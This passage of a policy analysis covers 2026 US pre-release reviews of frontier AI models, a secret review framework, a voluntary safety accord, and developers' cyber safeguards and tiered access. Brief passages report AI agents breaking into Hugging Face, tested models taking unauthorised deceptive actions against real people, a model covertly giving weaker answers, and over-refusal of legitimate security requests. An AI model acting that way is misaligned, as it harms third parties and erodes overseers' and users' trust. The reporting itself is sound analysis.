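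That overstates the disclaimer, which only declines to authorise a licensing system. But no published rule required OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, so the two sides agreed that it had no legal duty to wait. They disagreed about what had happened. OpenAI had waited for a green light and said that it received one. In June an administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, which is hard to reconcile with a decision resting "entirely" with the company.

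Each side also had a reason to prefer its own description. The president had postponed an order over fears that it would gradually lead to licensing, so he would not want his staff to be seen issuing permits. OpenAI was about to sell a powerful model to the public, and official approval would reassure its customers.

### Why OpenAI agreed

The rule set out earlier, C < p × L + G, compares the cost of complying with the expected cost of refusing. OpenAI has not published its costs in dollars, but days without general release can serve as a rough substitute. Complying took 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for about 18. If OpenAI expected the same punishment and put no value on goodwill, it should have complied when

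13 < p × 18

which means when it thought the chance of punishment was above 72%. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch to some extent. If it would have spent the first week on a limited release anyway, the request cost it only six more days, and the threshold falls to 33%.

Both figures are probably too high. Withdrawing a model from customers who have started to rely on it does more damage than making them wait, and on 24 June nobody knew when Fable 5 would return. Fable 5's absence also reduced OpenAI's losses from waiting, because fewer customers could switch to its closest rival. The goodwill also had some value to OpenAI, because officials were still designing the procedure for its next model.

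The events of 12 June would have raised p sharply. Before then, no American developer had seen the Commerce Department force a model off the market. Afterwards OpenAI knew that the department would do it within hours, even to a company that believed it had approval. Officials had also asked for GPT-5.6 by name, so OpenAI could not hope that they had another model in mind.

OpenAI's explanation fits this reasoning. OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which implies that it expected a refusal to cause more delay than it avoided. But it might have written the same sentence if it only thought that cooperative testing would go faster.

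The idea that OpenAI acted out of fear of a letter like Anthropic's is still an inference. OpenAI had begun showing GPT-5.6 to officials before that letter existed. It also said it was phasing the release for safety, because it could not predict every way people might misuse the model or combine it with other tools. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview in April for similar reasons, with no known government request. OpenAI might well have started with selected customers out of caution alone.

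OpenAI's caution does not explain the terms of the preview, though. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to about 20. OpenAI confirmed the request in writing and objected to the process while following it. The government was therefore probably responsible for how narrow the preview was, but it is much less clear that it was responsible for all 13 days.

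Officials were more open about the connection after GPT-5.6 went on sale. At a House hearing in July, Democratic congressman Ami Bera asked Kessler what could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

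## August to December 2026: a secret framework for reviewing models

The agencies finished the detailed rules for reviewing models under Executive Order 14409 around 1 August, and an official confirmed this two days later (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose what was in the rules, who had read them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

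On Tuesday 4 August, officials went through the framework's text with a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies accepted the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions who said officials did not intend to publish the text.

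### What the framework reportedly contains

Everything outsiders know about the rules themselves comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* has the most detail:

| Reported rule | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | What counts as "state of the art" or as a national security risk |
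| Open-weight models fall outside it | Whether their developers could still ask for a review |
| Developers should hand over a version close to the one they will release | How close |
| For up to 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Officials from several agencies carry out the review | Who has the last word |

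Some of these points have better support than others. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models. Nolan's own source said that officials had not clearly defined the two key terms. The report of limits on employees comes from Axios alone.

Nolan takes those limits to mean that a company's own staff could not freely use their new model while the government examined it. Axios did not specify whose employees it meant, and the limits could instead apply to government staff, since the June order asked for protections against insiders who might leak or steal a model. If Nolan is right, the rule addresses a real danger. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and an unreleased model was partly responsible. A review that covers only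 what the public will get would miss what a model can do inside the company that built it.

The reported definition also differs from the published order, under which the NSA's director designates models based on secret tests of their hacking ability. An open-weight model could do well enough in those tests to worry the NSA and still fall outside the framework.

### What the rules do to different developers

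The request for a near-final version can delay the launch of a closed model more than the 30-day limit alone would. Suppose a developer has trained a model and needs another 40 days to tune it and add safeguards. If it could hand over the early version at once, a 30-day review would finish before the planned launch. If officials want the version that exists on day 35, the review could last until day 65 and delay the launch by 25 days. Officials still have a good reason to ask for the later version, because the dispute over Fable 5 was about its safeguards, and an early version may not have any.

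Under the rule C < p × L + G, fear of punishment alone does not seem to justify accepting a 25-day delay. Fable 5 was off the market for about 18 days, so if every day counts equally, even certain punishment would do less harm than complying. But if a day of withdrawal does twice as much harm as a day of waiting, the loss equals 36 days of waiting, and a developer should comply if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 69%. The companies at the August briefing may also have expected much shorter reviews, valued officials' goodwill or feared a longer shutdown than Anthropic's.

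A closed developer will also find it awkward to argue that its model is not covered after telling customers that the model leads the field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as the most intelligent in the world, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, advertises Google's as having "state-of-the-art cybersecurity". The missing definition therefore matters less to the leading companies than to a company just behind them.

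Developers of open-weight models avoid the delay, although a review before release would be more useful for their models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released.

The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. Nolan points out that it keeps the models that worry Washington most out of the review, namely the open releases from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies probably would not have joined a voluntary American review anyway, and the review could have slowed down their American competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Lutnick and President Trump the week before the briefings, and Nvidia staff took part in the briefings.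 But nobody has reported that Huang asked for the exemption or that the administration granted it because of him.

In principle, a developer could now avoid a month's delay by publishing its model's weights. Anybody could then run the model without paying, so few companies with a leading model would publish the weights just to avoid the delay. The exemption is more likely to sway a company that was undecided about publishing. It may also hurt open developers. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and that they did not know whether they could submit their own models to get the same advantage.

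Small companies were mostly absent from the briefings. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many developers of less advanced systems, so a typical start-up probably has nothing to submit, but it cannot confirm this. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Vague threats can make cautious companies hold back models that officials never had in mind. Less obviously, vagueness also keeps companies away from a voluntary review they might have accepted.

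The uncertainty would be hardest on a small company that was catching up with the leaders. It would have to promise investors and customers a launch date without knowing whether officials would expect to see the model first. A large rival that had read the rules could plan for the review from the start.

### British testers wait their turn

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got access. "Because they're American companies," the official said, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

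The evidence is fairly strong for an unpublished request. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, says that Politico relied on the American official and a second person familiar with the matter. The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. All three sources were anonymous, but they included officials from both governments, and one of them defended the policy.

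Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, its newest restricted model, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". It declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it is unclear whether it also withheld a model from the British testers.

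Complying was easy for Anthropic because the British tests are voluntary, nobody has mentioned the institute buying anything from the company, and Anthropic had already lost two models for more than two weeks after failing to satisfy Washington. Compliance mainly hurts the quality of the testing. In 2025, British testers spent months attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards, and the company fixed many of the weaknesses they found. If an American review takes up most of the time between a model's completion and its launch, British testers may get access only after the public does.

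Tests in July may have given officials another reason for caution. The institute's researchers had given Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off some of the models' safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails and creating fake accounts on a site for programmers. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Nobody has reported that this prompted the request, and the official's explanation did not mention it. American testers who removed the same safeguards would run a similar risk.

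### The models launched from September to November

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to companies in Daybreak, its programme for vetted customers. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get access "over the coming days". Google's launches came in October. The table compares them with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had held back at the government's request.

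| Model | Limited access | Wider access | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, about 20 approved companies | 9 July, general release | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, Daybreak customers | The following days, paying ChatGPT users and developers | About a week |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None | 13 October, general release | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October, selected cyber defenders | 10 November, paying developers and businesses | 13 days |

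Astra was the more dangerous of OpenAI's two models but had the shorter wait. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026), it was the company's first model to reach the level that OpenAI calls "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI withheld the strongest hacking features from paying customers and gave them only to a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

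The shorter wait does not prove that officials had become more relaxed. Under the framework, the government examines a model before the developer launches it. If the system works as described, most of the delay happens before outsiders know a release is coming, so the dates in the table may leave out the part that officials control. Design Compass' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Astra* reports that before the launch, OpenAI postponed parts of its development and release schedule and strengthened its security, drawing on what it had learned from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's own agents had carried out that attack, so the company had reason to pause even without pressure from officials.

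Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October. Two weeks later it restricted Carbon, a stronger model, to a group of security teams. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a German account, says Google would next gradually admit more members of its Fairwind programme, which has more than 650 partners, including governments, national cybersecurity agencies, hospitals, power companies and banks. Organisations that apply fill in a form and undergo a background check. Only their internal security staff may use the model, with secure logins and their activity recorded, and they may not share their access.

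Google was also the most explicit about government testing. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a page in a British software directory, reports that Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Google promised other customers access "as soon as possible" but gave no date. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google gave access to paying developers and businesses on 10 November.

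The match between Carbon's 13 days and GPT-5.6's is probably a coincidence. Officials had asked OpenAI for a limited preview, but nobody has reported that they asked Google to limit Carbon's first users, and Google's statement is only about testing. Google also had the same ordinary reason to start with defenders that Anthropic had with Mythos Preview in April.

Several more launches followed within days. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. This pace makes full 30-day reviews difficult. For Neon to get one, Google would have had to hand it over by 19 October, nine days before announcing Carbon, and officials would have been examining both models at once. Either reviews are shorter than the 30-day limit, or officials review several models from the same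 company at the same time.

### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September President Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and published an accord on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House's later statement names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI. The accord's title refers to "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI of any kind.

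The accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that it also dealt with models gaining unintended access to computer systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

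All six companies except Musk's had made similar promises in 2023, while the Biden administration was seeking legislation. This time too, the White House was considering whether to give the promises legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that expects a law has reason to sign, because it can then argue that the law should require what it already does.

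The September text set no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
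| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and check that the company is complying |

The White House published this list, so it is clear what officials obtained, which is unusual for the second half of 2026. The promises are also specific enough to check. By New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, whereas it was much easier to dispute whether a company had kept a 2023 promise to test for dangers.

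The accord's commitments are still easy to keep. A company meets the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The auditors will also arrive a month before the companies need standards for their controls, so at first they may have little to measure the controls against. The board committees have only an aim to meet. The cost is trivial for companies of this size, and signing earns them some goodwill from an administration that had taken one signatory's models off the market in June. The accord may produce useful audits, but six companies signing it is weak evidence of pressure.

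### The dispute over secrecy

The framework's critics come from both sides of American politics. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a non-profit that wants enforceable AI rules, and 27 other organisations wrote to the president to ask for the framework's text. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour light regulation, to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more. They argued that the government would control access to extremely powerful technology, that the public should know the terms, and that briefing only the largest developers could entrench those companies.

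Some of them go further and call the framework a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion, but it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and wants Congress to grant that power temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Thierer objects to the burden as well as the secrecy, so publishing the framework would address only part of his complaint.

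The comparison with licensing fits June and July better than the autumn. OpenAI waited for approval before releasing GPT-5.6, and officials had a say over each of its early customers. No similar account has emerged for Astra or Carbon. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic remains an implicit threat to every later model, and a threat can still influence developers after officials stop mentioning it. But a developer that did not fear the Commerce Department might still submit its model, because testers with classified knowledge can find weaknesses that its own staff would miss.

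The group also imagines officials making one political party a trusted partner before an election and shutting out the other, though it doesn't claim this has happened. The example is useful mainly because it shows how a secret list could hide favouritism, since those shut out might never learn that the list existed.

The administration's main defence is that companies take part voluntarily, and it has a good legal case. Just Security argues that officials could not have created a compulsory licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. A company can decline a review without breaking the June order. In practice, though, Kessler's warning about export controls makes the choice less free. If a developer refused a review, launched a leading closed model and suffered no consequences, that would be better evidence that participation is voluntary than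 another disclaimer.

Even if participation were completely voluntary, that would not justify keeping the terms secret, because people usually expect to read an agreement before they sign up for it. Companies that were not invited to the briefing most need the text to be published. Calling the framework voluntary means little to them until they know what they would be agreeing to.

The other defence of secrecy is that a published review would show attackers what the government checks and what it does not. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* sets out this security argument, but notes that the administration has not made it in public. A related worry is that developers could train a model to do well on known tests without making it any safer.

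Both are good reasons to hide test questions and passing scores, which the June order already allows officials to classify separately. A description of where the government stores unreleased models, or who has early copies, might also help a thief. An attacker seems much less likely to benefit from knowing the definition of a covered model, the timetable, the officials responsible or the way to contest a decision. In its letter, the coalition asks for this second kind of information and concedes that some portions may have to stay secret.

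The leaks have further weakened the security argument for keeping the framework secret. Foreign intelligence services can now learn from Axios that the review covers closed models, takes up to 30 days and involves several agencies. Developers who have not seen the framework still lack wording they can use, because a start-up's lawyers cannot rely on an anonymous summary of a definition when deciding whether to postpone a launch.

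The White House has kept the framework secret. Officials told companies at the August briefing that they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor, but CBS News found the text still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued to obtain it. In October two Democratic senators asked how far the industry had influenced the rules, as Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). A week later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

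The US government has published rules like this before. Biden's 2023 order set a public reporting threshold for biological models, and developers could check their own records to see whether a model exceeded it. Hacking ability is harder to reduce to a number, so a published definition might be less exact, but small companies would still know more than they can find out now.

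## What developers changed, and how much of it pressure explains

The rules for reviewing models are secret, but outsiders can compare what developers sold before and after officials intervened. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards, sorted customers into tiers and made new promises to the government. Some of these changes started months before any known government request.

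### How Fable 5 decides what to block

Fable 5's classifiers judge computer security requests that range from clearly harmless, such as fixing a login page, to clearly dangerous, such as chaining several flaws into an attack. Many fall in between, such as a request to look for flaws in a program. Anthropic blocks the dangerous requests, the ambiguous ones and some that are probably harmless. It calls this last group the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

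A cleverly worded request may get past the classifier, but if the wording fools the classifier only slightly, the user gains something inside the margin and nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It distinguishes these from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a single dangerous ability, and from universal ones. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor, including the one Amazon found.

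This buffer leads to refusals for users. When a classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to a weaker model, initially Opus 4.8. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. Security researchers complained within a day. One wrote that "even asking for a code review" set off the guardrails, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*.

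Anthropic had built these safeguards before the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the blocks on hacking and biology on launch day. In the month before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Insurance Journal reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. The letter therefore cannot explain why Fable 5 was so strict at launch. Officials may have had some influence, because Anthropic had been discussing the coming executive order with them since about late April, but nobody has reported that they asked for these safeguards.

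### The classifier Anthropic retrained

While Fable 5 was off the market, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The company also acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change disrupts legitimate work.

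The security benefit was probably small, because an attacker whose request Fable 5 blocks can use one of the weaker models that matched its results in Anthropic's tests. Those included Opus 4.8, which received the blocked requests, although it has its own safeguards.

Before Anthropic made the change, Katie Moussouris, the security executive who had read Amazon's report, wrote in a post for her company, Luta Security, that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only weaken the model for defenders. The figure of over 99% suggests she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but the extra false alarms are the kind of harm she expected.

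Pressure explains this change better than any other cause. On 10 June an Anthropic spokesperson said of false alarms, "We are working to reduce these as fast as possible." Less than three weeks later the company announced a classifier that produced more of them, to block what it considered routine defensive work. Anthropic might have patched a well-publicised bypass anyway, but by its own reasoning a minor jailbreak was not urgent, and it had a strong incentive to satisfy the officials who were keeping its best model off the market.

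Users had forced a different change that same week. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Fable 5 secretly gave weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic had disclosed the limit in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours of the launch, and by the next day Anthropic had promised to make the limit visible.

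That reversal makes the false alarms harder to interpret. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly because users cannot easily probe what they cannot see. Visible safeguards had to be more robust, and the company warned that false alarms might increase. If a programmer ran into more refusals in July, the cause could therefore have been either the government's order or the users' complaints.

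### Biology and the safeguards on GPT-5.6

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all questions about biology blocked, then relaxed the block on 7 August. After the update, Fable 5 diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). People can now ask it about laboratory results or symptoms much more freely. It still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot use it for much of their research.

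Anthropic says it started with a very broad classifier because a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. To refine it, the company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It later offered verified life scientists looser safeguards on some of its models.

Nobody has reported that officials asked for either the original block or its relaxation. Anthropic did cite an American intelligence assessment of biological threats, so the government influenced its reasoning at least a little. But the company loosened the biology classifier only days after officials had briefed developers on the secret framework, which suggests that fear of the Commerce Department had not made Anthropic cautious about everything.

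OpenAI also made its safeguards stricter. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that those on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as earlier ones. A new system monitors patterns inside the model while it writes and pauses the text if they suggest that a harmful answer is coming. A second check then decides whether to let the text continue. Four private firms began attacking the safeguards on 3 June, three weeks before the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch.

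It is unclear whether officials changed the model itself during their review, a question Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) raised in July. OpenAI fixed everything the four firms found before the general release, but it has not identified any change American officials requested. The system card also mentions "additional steps" to keep high-risk organisations and countries away from the model's hacking abilities. The letter to Anthropic raised a similar concern about foreign intelligence services, but OpenAI did not say what prompted these steps.

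The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, and expected to find more after OpenAI had fixed the ones it reported. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 when that model returned to sale. Yet American officials had forced Fable 5 off the market and let GPT-5.6 go on general sale. They may have thought GPT-5.6 was less dangerous to begin with, but a developer could not conclude from the two cases that stronger safeguards would get it better treatment.

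### Tiers of access for security professionals

Strict safeguards create a demand for exceptions, because people who defend networks often need to do what attackers do. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI started its programme of exceptions, Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks who is asking and relaxes some restrictions for people who pass. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justified the programme on the grounds that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer or a thief.

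OpenAI had just classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "High" in hacking ability, a level at which the company's own safety policy requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers sent suspicious requests to an older, less capable model, much as Fable 5's classifiers did later.

OpenAI expanded the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. The announcement came a week after Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so competition may have influenced its timing. By May the programme had three levels:

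- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals, for tasks such as analysing malicious software and checking that a repair worked.
- A smaller group, with stronger checks on their identity and accounts, could use GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack systems they had permission to test.

Officials had some part in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that conversations with national security leaders, among others, "informed" the company's approach. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic's Mythos* adds that OpenAI showed the model to the White House and CAISI. This is evidence that OpenAI consulted officials, but it had already been running the programme for months.

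In August OpenAI renamed the upper levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. It tested how often each model completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining an administrator's powers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and level of access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
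| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this hardly changed the score because the model itself still refused most of the requests. OpenAI had to train a different model to carry them out. The test covers only the riskiest work, so it does not show how much Blue helps with everyday defence. Still, a month after Washington had restricted GPT-5.6, OpenAI was selling selected customers a version that would carry out almost all the hacking tasks in its test. Official pressure in 2026 affected who could use these hacking abilities much more than whether developers built them.

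Anthropic's programme also predates the June order. When Fable 5 came out, the programme already relaxed safeguards for verified security professionals. On launch day, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the company was planning a formal system for deciding who got Mythos 5. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers that included a Mythos model. Anthropic says independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can get only the "Defense" tier. Researchers at large companies can apply for more access, so the limits most affect people who work alone.

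Refusals were already a problem before the US government became involved. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (March 2026) examined 2,390 conversations in which people in a sanctioned defensive competition had asked AI models for help. The models refused 12.2% of the time, although every request was legitimate. Rates ranged from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one designed with an emphasis on safety. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

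Those figures could have served as a baseline, but nobody has published a comparable test of Fable 5 before and after Anthropic retrained its classifier. Nobody has measured how many flaws went unfixed because a defender lost access in June or gave up after a refusal. Researchers' complaints show that the restrictions affected some people's work, but not how much security the country gained or lost.

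### Anthropic's four promises

When the government lifted its order on 30 June, Anthropic published four commitments:

1. Early access. Government partners will get important new models, along with their safeguards, before a broad release, and Anthropic's technical staff will help them run tests.
2. Information sharing. The company will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the repairs, and give them its reports on attackers before it publishes them.
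3. Staff and computing power. Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official testing and research.
4. A common standard. It will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary standard for the security and testing of leading models.

Anthropic said these commitments combined existing work with new proposals. It had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, so the first commitment mostly extends an existing practice. The dedicated teams and computing power look newer, though the company gave no amounts for either. No published document shows that officials made the commitments a condition of lifting the order. But Anthropic announced them on the day the order ended, after more than two weeks of talks with the officials who had imposed it, so they were probably part of the settlement in practice.

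Anthropic's promise to hand over reports before publication is the closest American AI policy has come to the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers. It is weaker because Anthropic did not agree to wait for a reply or to consider deletions. Officials who read a report early could still ask for changes, and the public would probably not hear about it.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common standard for scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The standard is sensible, but it also serves Anthropic's interests. Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if weaker models could do the same things, so the standard might have spared Anthropic the shutdown. Anthropic later published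 a draft, asked for criticism, and invited outside researchers to help test the safeguards by submitting jailbreaks.

Pressure from Washington may have won more cooperation from developers on testing and hacking, but it did not stop them from retreating on their promises to the public. In July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. Anthropic came top of its ranking with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

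### What the laboratories publish

AI laboratories have become more secretive about research, and the best-documented case has a commercial explanation. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now publishing anything like Google's "transformer" paper, which introduced the design behind most of today's language models.

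The withheld papers suggest a commercial motive. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes stricter review for papers that competitors might find useful. These accounts come from current and former employees and mention no government request. DeepMind also changed its rules more than a year before the White House asked OpenAI to restrict a model.

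Safety research can stay private for similar reasons. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists reputation among the incentives to withhold it. The companies' choice of research subjects is also hard to attribute to officials. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate researchers concentrate on training and testing models before release and neglect what happens to users and society afterwards. Government testers have similar priorities, but the paper offers no evidence that the companies were following the testers.

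Several surveys have found that companies disclose little about their products:

- Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* asks developers to report on their own practices. In 2025 six of them, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, did not send a report, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves.
- *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention outside testers only vaguely and say little about their methods. Some analyses it cites found that such reporting had become worse.
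- Researchers who examined 30 AI agents found that the developers of only four had published a system card for the agent itself, according to University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

Published papers have meanwhile become easier to check. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers that documented at least five of the details needed to repeat the work rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. The study could not count papers that companies never submitted, so its results are compatible with the complaints of DeepMind's researchers. Its data also end before the events of 2026.

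Nobody has measured whether American officials changed what AI laboratories publish, or reported a request to withhold a paper. The two models under the most pressure were released with detailed system cards. Fable 5's disclosed enough to embarrass Anthropic into changing a safeguard, and GPT-5.6's included the British institute's finding that it could quickly break the model's protections. Officials may have asked for deletions that outsiders cannot see, but they did not prevent these unflattering disclosures.

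Reviews before release could still make AI research more secret by giving companies a reason not to release a model at all. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what would happen to models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. They mentioned that a company could use these models to speed up its own work, an advantage that exists whatever the government does. A review that starts only when a company wants to share a model would add another reason to keep it internal, but there is no evidence yet that any company has done so to avoid a review.

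### The launches of 2026

A restricted launch is easier to date than a change in research policy. This table shows the number of days from the start of each restriction until the public could use the model, with two exceptions. For Mythos 5, the count ends when the first partners regained access. For Mythos Preview, it ends when Anthropic released Fable 5, the first publicly available model of its class.

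| Model | Restriction | Days | Who is known to have asked | Evidence of the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations from 7 April | 63 | Nobody for the original limit; the White House opposed a longer list | Unnamed officials |
| Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 12 June | 19 | Commerce Department | Government letter |
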